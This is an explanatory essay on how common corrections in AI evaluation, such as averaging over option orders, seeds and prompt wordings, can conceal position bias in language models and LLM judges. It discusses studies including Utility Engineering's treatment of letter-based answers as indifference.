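# When Correcting for Bias in AI Evaluation Hides the Evidence of the Bias

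## What the corrections do and what they discard

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks that testers give an AI model to measure something about it, such as how much it knows, how well it reasons or which of two outcomes it prefers. Developers use the results to compare models, and governments use them to judge risks. Most of the evaluations discussed here test language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word.

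A language model's answers depend partly on things that shouldn't matter, including the order of the options, the wording of the prompt and random sampling. Testers correct for these known artifacts, mostly by averaging but also by subtraction or other adjustments, and report the result as a corrected score. The correction keeps one summary of the raw answers and discards another, and sometimes the discarded summary contained the only evidence that the model was ignoring the content of the question.

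Many researchers treat the discarded part as noise. *Utility Engineering* (2025) instead interprets it as a model's way of expressing indifference, while *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026) argues that the corrected score can itself be an artifact.

### Questions, judges and seeds

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to score, because a program can check the letter. A forced-choice question allows only the listed options, which don't include "equal" or "neither". A test of knowledge has a correct option, but a survey or a study of a model's values does not, and the tester wants to know which option the model picks and how firmly it sticks to that choice.

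Summaries, essays and chat replies have no answer key, so testers often use an LLM judge, a large language model that grades or compares other models' outputs. A pairwise judge picks the better of two responses, which is again a forced choice unless the tester allows ties. A pointwise judge scores each response by itself. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) separates the two formats because pairwise verdicts can look decisive even when the responses' pointwise scores hardly differ.

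A model can also give different answers to the same question. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software then draws one. Sampling temperature is a setting that flattens or sharpens those probabilities before the draw. At a high temperature, unlikely continuations come up more often. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely one, so in theory a prompt has a single answer, but outputs can still vary in practice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which joins nine countries and the European Union, publishes guidance for outside testers. Its *Best Practice* (2026) warns that outputs vary even at temperature zero, for instance because of how a provider batches requests. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measured this variation in agents, which are models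 that work through a task in many steps. Across ten runs of each configuration, lowering the temperature to zero never reduced the variation between runs.

A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, and evaluators use the word for two different things. A training seed fixes the random choices made while training a model. In the fine-tuning runs of *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), it set the starting values of some of the weights and the order of the training examples, while the data, settings and number of steps stayed the same. A sampling seed only determines which answers the software draws from a finished model. *Projected Distillation* (2026) reports three models that differ only in training seed and scored 0.749, 0.311 and 0.688 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Changing the sampling seed on one fixed model typically moved its score by about 0.006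 on the large test suites. An error bar over sampling seeds therefore does not show how much the score would change with another training run.

### Four corrections

Order counterbalancing is meant to remove position bias, a tendency to choose an option because of its position or letter, regardless of its content. The tester asks the same question with the options in every order, or in a balanced set of orders, translates each letter back into the option it stood for, and averages the results. Two options need two orders. Four options have 24 possible orders, and each requires another run of the model, so testers commonly use only the four rotations (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC), which put every option in every position once. Averaging preserves how often the model chose each option but discards how often it chose each position.

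Averaging over seeds is meant to remove luck. An average over sampling seeds estimates how one finished model usually performs, and an average over training seeds estimates how a training method usually turns out. Both averages discard the spread between runs. *Signal and Noise* (2025) calls this spread seed noise when it comes from training, and defines it as the standard deviation of the final scores of models that share a configuration but differ in their seed, after averaging the last few saved states of each run.

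A prompt ensemble is a set of differently worded prompts with the same meaning. The tester pools their results so that the final figure does not depend on a single choice of words. One prompt might ask which of two summaries is better, another might ask the model to pick the stronger summary, and a third might put the instruction after the texts instead of before them. A reader cannot tell from the pooled figure whether the wordings agreed.

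Calibration adjusts scores or probabilities using an estimate of the instrument's bias or error rates. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) describes a common version for multiple-choice tests, called prior correction. The tester estimates on a small sample of questions how strongly the model favours each letter, regardless of which option it labels, and divides that preference out of the remaining answers. With an LLM judge, a tester can compare some of its verdicts with human ones and adjust the totals for the errors. Calibration needs fewer runs than asking everything in every order, but it depends on an estimate that may not fit every question. If the tester publishes only the adjusted score, readers can't tell how large the adjustment was.

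### The arithmetic of swapping two options

Suppose a model must choose between x and y. Let p1 be the chance that it chooses x when x comes first, and p2 the chance when x comes second. Counterbalancing averages the two, giving (p1 + p2)/2, and discards the difference, p1 − p2, which is zero if position has no effect.

| Behaviour | p1 | p2 | Corrected score | Discarded difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
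| Always picks the first option | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Always picks the second option | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Answers at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always prefers x | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Picks x when it is first, answers at random when it is second | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Picks x three times in four wherever it stands | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

The top three rows all score 0.5, the neutral value that a corrected score takes when content has no effect. On a test with four options, the neutral value is 25%. Won and colleagues compare the model that always picks the first option to a student who marks the first answer on every paper without reading it. An examiner who reverses the options on half the papers records exactly 50% and wrongly concludes that the student is a balanced thinker.

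Claude Opus 4.8 answered one of the paper's dilemmas 20 times under each ordering and chose the letter B all 40 times, so its corrected score was 0.50. On the same dilemma, Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the labels were swapped, and scored 0.93 for one side.

The bottom two rows of the table show that the problem also affects scores away from the neutral point. A score of 0.75 can come from a steady but moderate preference or from a strong one that a position effect partly overrides. With a corrected score of s, the size of the difference cannot exceed 2s or 2(1 − s), whichever is smaller. A score of 1 therefore leaves no room for a position effect. At 0.9 the difference is at most 0.2 in either direction, and at 0.5 it can take any value from −1 to 1. The corrected score thus carries the least information about position at 0.5, where a reader is most tempted to conclude that the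 model has no view.

This arithmetic preserves the evidence, because anyone with both the mean and the difference can recover p1 and p2 by adding half the difference to the mean and subtracting half from it. Like the other corrections, counterbalancing maps several kinds of behaviour onto one number, but the evidence is lost only if the tester reports neither the raw answers nor the discarded statistic. Reporting habits are still unsettled. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released draft guidance in January 2026, and its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. NAAIMES advises testers to keep full logs of inputs and outputs because summary statistics alone are insufficient. With such logs, a later reader can compute the difference even if the testers never did.

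Questions with four options behave in the same way, and one experiment shows both the benefit and the danger of correcting. In *Bits or permutations?*, Khan, L and Misri (2026) stored the weights of small language models with fewer and fewer bits, which saves memory but damages the models. One question asks which items would be most useful at home during a power failure. Qwen3-0.6B with 4-bit weights chose slot A under all four rotations of the options, so it was right only when the flashlights and batteries were in that slot. Yet when the researchers averaged the probabilities behind those four answers, the correct option came first, at 0.38 against 0.24 for the runner-up, so the correction revealed that the model had some knowledge of the answer.

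At 3 bits the same model spread its answers very unevenly over the four slots. It still scored 25.4% over 1,200 questions, practically the neutral point, so the score alone would suggest random guessing. Khan and colleagues measure the unevenness as a distance from an even spread. The distance here was 0.62, on a scale that reaches 0.75 when a model always uses one slot. A value that high is possible only if a single slot takes nearly nine answers in ten.

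### The swap-flip rate

The swap-flip rate summarizes how often order matters. It is the share of pairs on which swapping the two options changes which one the model chooses. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, count a flip whenever a judge picks the same position in both orders, which is equivalent in a forced choice. They had four language models write summaries of equal length for 200 Guardian science articles, then showed every pair to four LLM judges in both orders. With forced choice, the rate ranged from 24% to 53%, depending on the judge and on whether the article came before or after the summaries. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports a similar check on 1,120 pairs of answers, in which verdicts were inconsistent on 25% of pairs for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44% for a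 small Qwen model and 76% for Llama3-8B-Instruct.

These figures need careful interpretation because a judge that answers at random also flips. If the answers in the two orders are independent draws, the chance of a flip is p1(1 − p2) + (1 − p1)p2. This is 1 for a judge that always picks the first option, 0 for one that always prefers x, and 0.5 for one that guesses at random. A swap-flip rate of 50% could therefore mean that a judge goes by position on half the pairs and by content on the rest, or that it guesses on all of them. Repeating each question several times in the same order distinguishes these cases, because a judge that goes strictly by position will give the same answer each time, while a guessing judge's answers will vary. *The Coin Flip Judge?* uses "flip rate" for this instability across identical repetitions. That differs from the swap-flip rate, since a judge that always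 picks the first option flips on every swap and never on a repetition. If the draws are independent, two answers given in different orders disagree, on average, at least as often as two given in the same order.

Judges that flip at different rates can also have the same corrected accuracy. Suppose that one response in each pair is better. On a pair that flips, the judge is right in one order and wrong in the other, so, as *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out, its accuracies in the two orders add up to one. Each flipping pair therefore counts as half correct in the corrected accuracy. A score of 75% can come from a judge that is right in both orders on 75 pairs in a hundred and wrong in both on 25, or from one that is right in both orders on 50 pairs and flips on the other 50. The second judge is never wrong in both orders, so a tester could set its flips aside and trust every remaining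 verdict.

### Average bias and sensitivity to order

A model can lean towards the first slot on some questions and the second on others, so its answers can split about evenly across a whole test even when order affects them. People often check for position bias by counting how many answers fall on each slot across the test, and they wrongly conclude from an even split that order does not matter.

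*Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (Liusie, Fathullah and Gales, 2024) defines positional bias and permutation sensitivity separately. Positional bias is the distance between a uniform distribution and the average probability the model gives each label over all orders of the options. Permutation sensitivity is the expected distance between the model's probabilities for the options under two different orders. A model can have zero bias and still be sensitive to order, but if its sensitivity is zero, its bias must be zero too, because a model that always follows the content uses every label equally often once each option has appeared in every position.

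In the two-option case, each pair has a difference, p1 − p2. Average bias is the mean of these differences with their signs, and sensitivity is the mean of their absolute values. Suppose a judge always picks the first option on fifty of a hundred pairs and always picks the second on the other fifty. Half the differences are 1 and half are −1, so the average bias is zero even though the judge flips on every pair.

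A real judge's position biases can almost cancel out. In the experiment of Zarei and colleagues, with the summaries placed before the article, GPT-OSS-120b chose the first slot in both orders on 11.33% of the 1,200 pairs and the second slot in both orders on 12.33%. The net lean is only one percentage point, even though the preferred summary changed with the order on almost 24% of pairs. DeepSeek-V3.1, with the article placed first, chose the first slot both times on 52.25% of pairs and the second on only 1%, a bias that counting how often each slot was chosen would reveal. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports a milder case of cancelling in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where the estimated average position effect is close to zero but 142 comparisons still depended on order. Of these, 38 went to the front position, 68 went to the back and 36 followed neither pattern.

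The gap also appears outside pairwise judging. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) tracked how often a model chose an "unknown" option instead of answering. Using one fixed order of the options misstated the overall rate by only 0.21 percentage points, but 7.8% of the questions switched between "unknown" and an answer when the options were reordered. The fixed order was therefore good enough for measuring the overall rate, but not for identifying which questions the model declines to answer.

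The bias also affects rankings. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared judges' rankings under a fixed order with their rankings under balanced orders. Even with GPT-OSS-120B, which had the smallest average bias of the judges in that study, the top-ranked response changed in 21% to 38% of cases.

Ok and colleagues expressed the distinction as an exact formula. They asked every question under all rotations of its options and measured how unevenly the answers fell across the letters, as the standard deviation of the letters' shares. If the model chooses the same option in every rotation, the question adds nothing to this unevenness, because that option appears under each letter once. They counted a question as flipping if the chosen option changed between any of the rotations, which with more than two options is broader than a change between two orders. The standard deviation therefore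 equals the share of questions that flip, multiplied by how unevenly the answers to those questions are spread across the letters. If the flipping questions favor different letters, their answers can be spread almost evenly even when many questions flip.

Calibration can remove a model's average positional bias while leaving its answers sensitive to the order of the options. For Llama-7B on ReClor, a test of logical reading comprehension, Liusie and colleagues measured a positional bias of 0.61 and a permutation sensitivity of 0.99. They then rescaled the label probabilities so that each label received an equal share on average. The bias dropped to 0.02, low enough to pass almost any check, but the sensitivity fell only to 0.72, because one set of weights cannot correct a bias that changes from question to question. Accuracy rose from 38.8% to 40.8%, whereas averaging over all 24 orders raised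 it to 48.6%.

Even a check on individual questions can miss an order effect, depending on which orders the tester tried. *Rotation Is Not Enough* (Yuan and Yuan, 2026) describes an effect in which option A gains from standing before B, B from standing before C, and C from standing before A. Rotating ABC into BCA and then CAB never reverses this cycle, so the effect is equally strong in all three orders. It therefore stays in the average and causes no disagreement for an audit to find, but reversed orders expose it. On questions with six options, six rotations left 13.5% of the order-related variance in the averaged predictions of the model Qwen3.8-27B, while six orders that included reversals left 5.2%. Yuan and Yuan also prove that the total order effect is the sum of the disagreement visible among a set of orders and the order effect left in their average. On the seven models they tested,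 audits by rotation caught between 86% and 95% of the total.

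## The view that averaging removes noise and leaves the signal

Researchers who run a randomised trial assign patients to treatments by chance, so that age, wealth and anything else they failed to measure affect both groups about equally. Pollsters use chance in the same way to deal with the order of answer options. According to Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, people who fill in a questionnaire themselves tend to choose options near the top of a list, while people on the telephone more often choose those they hear late. Pew therefore shuffles many of its lists for each respondent. It says that this spreads the bias randomly, but does not claim that it eliminates order effects. Pew generally keeps the order of scales such as "excellent, good, only fair, poor", because the order helps people to answer, and at most reverses the scale for some respondents.

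The case for averaging in AI evaluation rests on the same reasoning. The order in which a tester pastes in two summaries does not change which one is better, so neither order is more correct than the other. A result from a single order partly reflects this arbitrary choice, and averaging over all orders removes its influence. Testers also have an advantage over pollsters, because a model can answer the same question afresh in every order, while people remember a question they have just answered. The order effect can therefore cancel within each question and not only across a sample. Many testers extend the argument to random seeds and prompt wordings.

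### When the average is the right estimate

Suppose a model would choose x with probability s if position had no influence, and that putting x first adds d to that probability while putting it second subtracts d. Then p1 = s + d and p2 = s − d, and their average is s. On this account, position bias is an error added to the model's real answer, and counterbalancing removes it. But the account is hard to test because any values of p1 and p2 fit it for some s and d. For example, a model that always picks the first option fits with s = 0.5 and d = 0.5.

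Another argument for averaging, which does not need this assumption, follows from an identity that Yuan and Yuan prove for the squared error of a model's predicted probabilities. If a tester picks one order at random, the expected error equals the error of the average over all orders plus the variance between orders. Averaging removes the variance, so on this measure it can't do worse than a random order is expected to do. A particular order may have a lower error than the average, but a tester without the correct answers can't tell which.

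The gains can be large on questions that have a correct answer. On six-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, Yuan and Yuan found that averaging over six balanced orders raised the accuracy of Qwen3.8-27B from 64.0% to 69.6% and that of Gemma-4-31B from 69.8% to 76.5%. When models judged which of four responses was best, averaging over four orders raised the accuracy of Qwen3.8-27B from 83.9% to 87.8% and that of the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B from 49.1% to 62.0%. Averaging helps because a preference for slot B benefits every option equally over balanced orders, while a preference for the correct option benefits the same option every time.

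### GPT-4 and ChatGPT as judges in 2023

*Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gave an early demonstration of the problem and proposed balancing the order of the replies as a remedy. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored pairs of chatbot replies to 80 questions, with a prompt telling them not to let the order affect their judgment. With ChatGPT as the judge, the open model Vicuna-13B beat ChatGPT's own replies on 2.5% of questions when Vicuna's reply came first and on 82.5% when it came second.

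Wang and colleagues reported a conflict rate, which is a swap-flip rate that also counts changes to or from a tie. When Vicuna-13B was compared with ChatGPT, the rate was 46.3% with GPT-4 as the judge and 82.5% with ChatGPT as the judge. When Vicuna-13B was compared with the weaker Alpaca-13B, the rates fell to 5.0% and 52.5%. GPT-4's conflicts occurred mostly on pairs with close scores, as one would expect if position mostly decides the cases where the answers are hard to rank by content.

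Their remedy, balanced position calibration, applies order counterbalancing to the replies' scores. To check that the benefit did not come merely from asking more often, they compared six samples in a single, randomly chosen order with three samples in each order. Agreement with the majority verdict of three human annotators rose from 60.9% with one order to 62.5% with both for GPT-4, and from 55.6% to 58.7% for ChatGPT. On 80 questions, these gains amount to one to three extra verdicts, so they are weak evidence by themselves, although agreement rose for both models.

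The paper's results table lists the conflict rate as "N/A" once the orders are balanced, but Wang and colleagues still used the disagreement. They measured how much the verdicts on each question varied across samples and orders, and sent the 20% of questions with the most variation to people. GPT-4's agreement with the human majority rose to 73.8%. Some of that gain is automatic, because the same majority supplied both the replacement verdicts and the answer key. Still, in their test with ChatGPT, choosing questions by this variation worked better than choosing them at random, so the variation that averaging removes helped locate the judge's mistakes.

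Position bias has since shrunk on tests with correct answers, though not everywhere. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the correct answer to every question in slot A, then in B, C and D, and measured the gap between the best and worst accuracy. On the English questions of MMLU, a broad knowledge test, the gap was 15.3 percentage points for the small model Qwen3-1.7B and 3.6 for GPT-5.2 when the models answered directly. Models that reason at length before answering showed almost no gap. On Chinese questions, however, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points even with a prompt to think step by step. Small gaps on knowledge tests also don't rule out position bias in questions of preference. In the dilemma described earlier, Claude Opus 4.8 chose the letter B 40 times.

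### Ten orders of a scoring rubric

A pointwise judge sees only one response, but it could still show position bias when choosing a score from a rubric. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* treats this choice as a multiple-choice question, in which the judge picks from a list of scores from 1 to 5, each with a description. The researchers tested six open-weight judges, two each from the GPT-OSS, Qwen3.5 and Gemma-3 families, on four datasets of chat replies, stories and news summaries.

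They used ten orders of the scores, the five rotations of 1-2-3-4-5 and the five of 5-4-3-2-1. Every score therefore appeared in every position twice, and a judge without position bias would choose each position 20% of the time. On the summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first position more often, 27.8% of the time compared with 16.8% for the last. A tester could not have corrected both judges by assuming that models favour the first option.

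The researchers then compared three strategies, each of which used ten judgments per item:

- the ten balanced orders
- ten random orders
- the usual order from 1 to 5, repeated ten times

The stories and summaries came with human ratings, so the six judges gave twelve comparisons. In eight of them, scores from balanced orders correlated better with the human ratings than scores from the fixed order, by between 0.018 and 0.083. The fixed order was never better by a statistically detectable margin. Balanced and random orders were indistinguishable in ten of the twelve, so a tester who only wants better agreement with people can shuffle the rubric instead of balancing the orders exactly.

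For the judges that benefited from averaging over orders, the first three orders gave about two thirds of the improvement between one order and ten, and the first five gave about 85%. Repeating the fixed order ten times gave only 8% of the gain from ten balanced orders, because the judges ran at temperature zero and gave nearly the same score each time. This also put the fixed order at a disadvantage, because ten nearly identical scores average to roughly a whole number, while scores from different orders can average to 3.4 or 3.7. Such fractional averages may track human ratings more closely even where position bias is weak. The researchers attribute the improvement to averaging over different orders, not to exact balance.

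They call the removal of bias "mechanical" but better agreement with humans "conditional". The removal follows from the design, because if every score appears in every position equally often, a preference for one position can't favour any score in the average. Averaging improves agreement with humans only if the order had distorted some scores more than others. A position bias that raises all scores equally doesn't change their correlation with human scores. Averaging also doesn't remove any other bias in the judge or the human raters.

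The researchers conclude that balanced orders help when the judge is strongly biased, but their results fit that rule only loosely. Gemma-3-12B had the second-strongest position bias of the six judges on the stories and gained nothing from balanced orders, while Qwen3.5-27B had a much weaker bias on the same stories and gained 0.076. The strength of the average bias evidently doesn't predict well how much a particular judge will benefit.

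The order of the rubric affected the choice of winner more than the overall correlation. The changes in the top-ranked response, described earlier for GPT-OSS-120B, occurred with all six judges, on 15% to 41% of prompts depending on the judge and dataset. Some of these changes may only have broken ties, since the four candidate responses to a prompt can share a whole-number score on a five-point scale. Even so, a developer who trains a model on the top-ranked responses would train it on different responses.

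Balancing the scores corrected only the factor the researchers had varied. When one prompt asked for scores on several criteria, such as coherence and relevance, the order of the criteria also mattered. It had a detectable effect in 58 of 60 tests and moved one criterion's average score by as much as 0.80 points on the five-point scale. Averaging over the different orders of criteria improved agreement with humans in six of twelve comparisons.

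### Thirty-two versions of one question

Several such factors can also act together. In *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values in language models, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) argue that reordering the options is the only workable remedy when a provider returns a model's text without its probabilities. As part of their evidence, they cite an experiment in which GPT-4 chose one slot up to 91.67% of the time and only pooling all 32 versions of the prompt resolved the bias.

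The figure comes from Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*. They showed GPT-4 three sets of items, such as three lists of countries, and asked which of the last two was closer to the first. They varied five features of the prompt, each with two settings:

- letters or symbols as labels
- the order of the labels
- the order of the sets
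- whether the question asked for the closer or the farther set
- whether the model had to explain its answer

Combining the settings in every possible way gives 2⁵ = 32 prompts. With 180 triplets of sets, the design produced 5,760 observations, of which GPT-4 completed 5,447.

Overall, GPT-4 chose the first option 63.21% of the time. The 91.67% figure comes from its most biased arrangement, in which the labels ran A, B, C and the question asked for the closer set. The favoured option was both first and labelled B, so the figure combines a preference for a position with a preference for a letter. Llama 3.1 reached 99.44% in its most biased arrangement, which used symbols instead of letters.

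Attempts to fix the prompt did not work. Replacing letters with symbols weakened GPT-4's preference for particular labels, but it then chose the first option 73.35% of the time, up from 53.55%. In a follow-up with single words, telling the model that the order and labels were random made almost no difference. Brucks and Toubia conclude that no prompt is neutral, and recommend pooling many prompts instead of searching for a perfect one.

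To test this, Brucks and Toubia took the majority answer over all 32 prompts for each triplet. They had filled the sets at random, so an unbiased model should choose the one they called Set 2 about half the time. The majority answer was Set 2 in 50.01% of cases for GPT-4 and 50.06% for Llama 3.1. This shows that 32 prompts were enough to remove the imbalance, but not that a tester needs all 32. They suggest balancing only the order and the labels when the full design costs too much.

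They also point out that a coin flip would pass the same test. To check whether the pooled answers were good, they compared GPT-4's choices between single words with a rough measure of similarity from Word2Vec, an older program that represents words as lists of numbers. Pooling made the answers more accurate as well as less biased, and the case for averaging depends on the gain in accuracy.

### An average answers a question about averages

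Defenders of averaging can accept that it does not repair the model. Yuan and Yuan write that their balanced orders "average a model's preferences rather than correct them", and that being close to the average over all orders is not the same as being correct. On questions where order changed Llama-3.1-8B's verdict as a judge, better-balanced orders reduced its flips from 23.5% to 19.7% but raised its accuracy by only 0.06 percentage points.

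Whether the average is the right figure also depends on what the tester wants to know. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (Li and Ding, 2026) studied judges that accept or reject each item in a batch within a single prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted a research proposal 73.0% of the time after rejecting the previous one, but 66.6% of the time after accepting it. Li and Ding proved that, under their statistical model of such judges, shuffling the batch and averaging the verdicts will identify the best item, given enough runs and a large enough lead over the other items.

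Averaging is less reliable for comparing the quality of two groups of items. In their model, an S-shaped curve converts an item's quality into its chance of acceptance, so the average acceptance rate depends on how widely quality varies as well as on its average. Suppose every proposal in one group has a 38% chance of acceptance. A second group with the same average quality might have half its proposals at 68% and half at 15%, for an average of over 41%. The higher average correctly shows that the judge accepts the second group more often, but it would mislead a tester who wanted to know which group is better on average. In simulations with two groups of equal average quality, a standard test on the averages wrongly found a difference more often as the data increased, from 18.1% of the time with 30 batches to 54.9% with 150.

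Two judges with the same average score can also produce different decisions. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, show that when votes are split evenly between the two orders, dependence on position can push them towards ties even if the judge favours the correct answer. Suppose one judge always picks the better response when it comes first and picks it 20% of the time when it comes second, while another picks it 60% of the time in either position. Both have a corrected score of 0.6. If each judge votes twice in each order, the first ties on 64% of pairs and the second on about 35%. A tester who discards ties would therefore get a clear verdict from the first judge only a little over half as often as from the second.

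## The view that order effects express indifference

A person who must choose between two equally good options may take the first one every time. *Utility Engineering* argues that a language model that answers "A" in both orders is doing the same thing. It finds the options about equally good and falls back on a fixed letter because the question doesn't allow the answer "equal". If so, a corrected score of 0.5 accurately represents the model's indifference.

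Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, wrote the paper to find out whether language models have coherent preferences. They call preferences coherent if they are complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two outcomes, the model either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity means that a model that prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. A model can therefore be indifferent between many pairs of outcomes and still have coherent preferences. But if its answer of "A" in both orders expressed no attitude to the options, not even indifference, its preferences would be incomplete.

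### From forced choices to utilities

The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. In each question, they presented two of these as observations about the world, asked the model which implied state of the world it would prefer, and told it to reply only "A" or "B". They asked 23 models such questions, ten times in each order at a temperature of 1, and pooled each model's 20 answers about a pair into one percentage. They used only this percentage, the corrected score for that pair, in the next step.

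That step fits a random utility model. A utility is a number that represents how much someone values an outcome, and in a random utility model this number varies from one comparison to the next. The version used here goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, whose 1927 law of comparative judgment *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) describes as the theoretical foundation of the method. It gives each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Each comparison works as if the language model drew one value from each curve and chose the outcome with the higher draw. The probability of choosing x over y is then

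P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

The square root is the combined spread of the two curves, and Φ converts a distance measured in spreads into a probability. If the mean for x is higher by one combined spread, the model chooses x 84% of the time. If the combined spread doubles and the means don't change, that falls to 69%. If the means are equal, the model chooses x 50% of the time, whatever the spread.

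A program adjusts the 500 means and 500 standard deviations until the predicted percentages match the recorded ones as closely as possible. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, but the researchers ask about only 8,965 of them. After a random start, the program mostly picks pairs of outcomes that have similar estimated utilities and have been compared few times so far. The data therefore contain many close comparisons, so it matters a good deal how the method treats a model that answers them based on the option's letter.

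*Utility Engineering* tests the fit on randomly chosen pairs that the program has not used. Accuracy is the share of these pairs for which the fitted utilities correctly predict the outcome the model chose more often. GPT-4o reached 92.0%, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random. The paper also reports confidence, which is the percentage of answers that went to the outcome the model chose more often, averaged over all pairs. It was 90.3% for GPT-4o and 58.7% for the random model, which stayed above 50% because 20 random answers seldom split ten to ten. A model that always answered "A" would get the lowest possible confidence, 50%.

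### The evidence in Appendix G

Soon after the first version came out in February 2025, readers posted examples in which the order of the options seemed to influence the answer more than the options did. The researchers responded by adding Appendix G, which describes order effects as a learned strategy for representing indifference. Its evidence comes from the models' answers, and it doesn't cover how training might have produced such a strategy.

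The appendix first covers pairs with a confidence below 70%. On these pairs, GPT-4o often favoured the letter A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured B. Each model tended to favour the same letter across all its low-confidence pairs, as one would expect if it defaulted to that letter when it preferred neither option.

Part of this pattern is automatic, because a pair on which the model always answers "A" has a confidence of exactly 50%, so strong order effects can't appear on high-confidence pairs. More informatively, when these two models lacked a clear favourite, they often stuck to one letter although they could have varied their answers at random. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), which estimates position bias as a separate term in its model of choice, likewise finds the effects concentrated where two options are close in utility. But a constant bias towards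 one letter would also produce this result, because it can only change choices that are already close.

Order effects also become rarer as models grow. *Utility Engineering* reports that larger models are more confident in choosing the same outcome in either order. If order effects express indifference, larger models have preferences on more pairs and give the stock answer less often. The trend is equally compatible with larger models being less prone to position bias.

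The researchers' main evidence is that averaging over the two orders improves prediction. Across a wide range of models, utilities fitted with averaging were markedly more accurate on held-out pairs than utilities fitted without it. Suppose a model always answers "A" when it compares a kayak with a horse. If the tester asks only with the kayak first, the model appears to prefer the kayak 100% of the time, and the program has to place the kayak well above the horse even if every other comparison suggests they are close. Averaging changes the recorded preference to 50%, so the program places them close together. If this agrees with the model's other choices, the predictions improve.

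The appendix calls the improvement strong evidence that models use a fixed letter to signal neutrality. But we should also expect an improvement if order effects are just noise, because averaging would cancel the noise and make the model's other choices easier to predict.

The version of *Utility Engineering* published at NeurIPS later in 2025 adds a more general defence, that order effects don't make preferences unsuitable for modelling and that all that matters is whether the fitted utilities are accurate once averaging has removed the effects. This check would expose a model that answered every question by letter, because averaging would record every pair as 50% and leave nothing to rank the options by. The check is much less sensitive to a model that answers by letter on one pair in ten. The utilities could predict the other nine pairs well, and the overall accuracy would stay high whatever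 the letter answers meant.

### Three thousand dollars or a car

The appendix illustrates its argument with a choice between a sum of money and a car. GPT-4o answered as follows:

| Money offered | Answer with money as A | Answer with car as A | Corrected score for money |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | B (car) | A (car) | 0 |
| $3,000 | A (money) | A (car) | 0.5 |
| $10,000 | A (money) | B (money) | 1 |

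GPT-4o took the options into account, since it consistently chose the car over $1,000 and $10,000 over the car. A tester who saw only the middle row, where it answered "A" both times, might conclude that it ignores them. The sum in that row lies between $1,000 and $10,000, and somewhere in that range the money must become as attractive as the car. GPT-4o therefore answered by letter where a model with sensible preferences would be least decided. Averaging the two answers gives 0.5, which leads the program to value the car at about $3,000.

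Three sums are too few to show how wide the undecided range is. GPT-4o might answer "A" in both orders only very near $3,000, or it might do so all the way from $1,500 to $9,000. If the range is wide, it probably includes sums that GPT-4o likes slightly more or slightly less than the car, with the letter overriding the preference. *Utility Engineering* itself describes GPT-4o as lacking a strong opinion on intermediate trade-offs, which is a weaker claim than exact indifference. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) investigates, among other questions, whether position only breaks ties or distorts real preferences.

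### Replies to the critics

Mazeika also defended the averaging in online discussions of the paper, comparing the models to people who always pick "A" when they are indifferent between two outcomes. The authors pointed out that behavioural economists commonly use forced choices. An indifferent person still has to pick something, and may always say "A" or choose at random. With both orders in the data, the answers split evenly either way, and a random utility model correctly treats an even split as indifference.

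Asking a model to explain its choice may not settle whether it was indifferent. Mazeika reported, based on a few examples, that models tend to rationalise an answer after giving it, so a model that chooses each of two outcomes equally often won't always say it is indifferent.

One critic reran parts of the study on the smaller GPT-4o-mini. When option A was a life saved from terminal illness and option B was $30, the model chose the money 68% of the time. With the options swapped, it chose the life almost every time. The corrected score for the life is about 66%, below the 70% threshold for low confidence. If this order effect expressed indifference, GPT-4o-mini would hardly distinguish between a human life and $30.

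The result was not stable, however. When Mazeika gave the model the same prompt, it chose the life more than 95% of the time. The critic repeated the question and sometimes got a split of about 60–40 for the money, and sometimes about 90–10 for the life. Mazeika added that the fitted utilities placed nearly all the sums of money below the saved lives. The fit combines thousands of comparisons, so one odd pair has little influence on the ranking.

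The critic had also suggested estimating a utility for the favoured position, which would show how many dollars or lives it was "worth" to a model. This would have kept the order effect in the results as a separate quantity. The critic later doubted the idea, partly because Mazeika's argument about neutrality seemed sensible.

Another participant defended the paper by arguing that order is just one of many factors that contribute to the variance in a Thurstonian model and needs no special treatment. The arithmetic partly supports this. Suppose the mean utility of x is one combined standard deviation above that of y, and being listed first adds twice that much to an option's utility. The model then chooses x 99.9% of the time when x comes first and 16% of the time when it comes second, for an average of 58%. A model with no position bias but a combined standard deviation five times as large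 would also choose x 58% of the time. The fitted standard deviations can therefore absorb a position effect, at least for a single pair.

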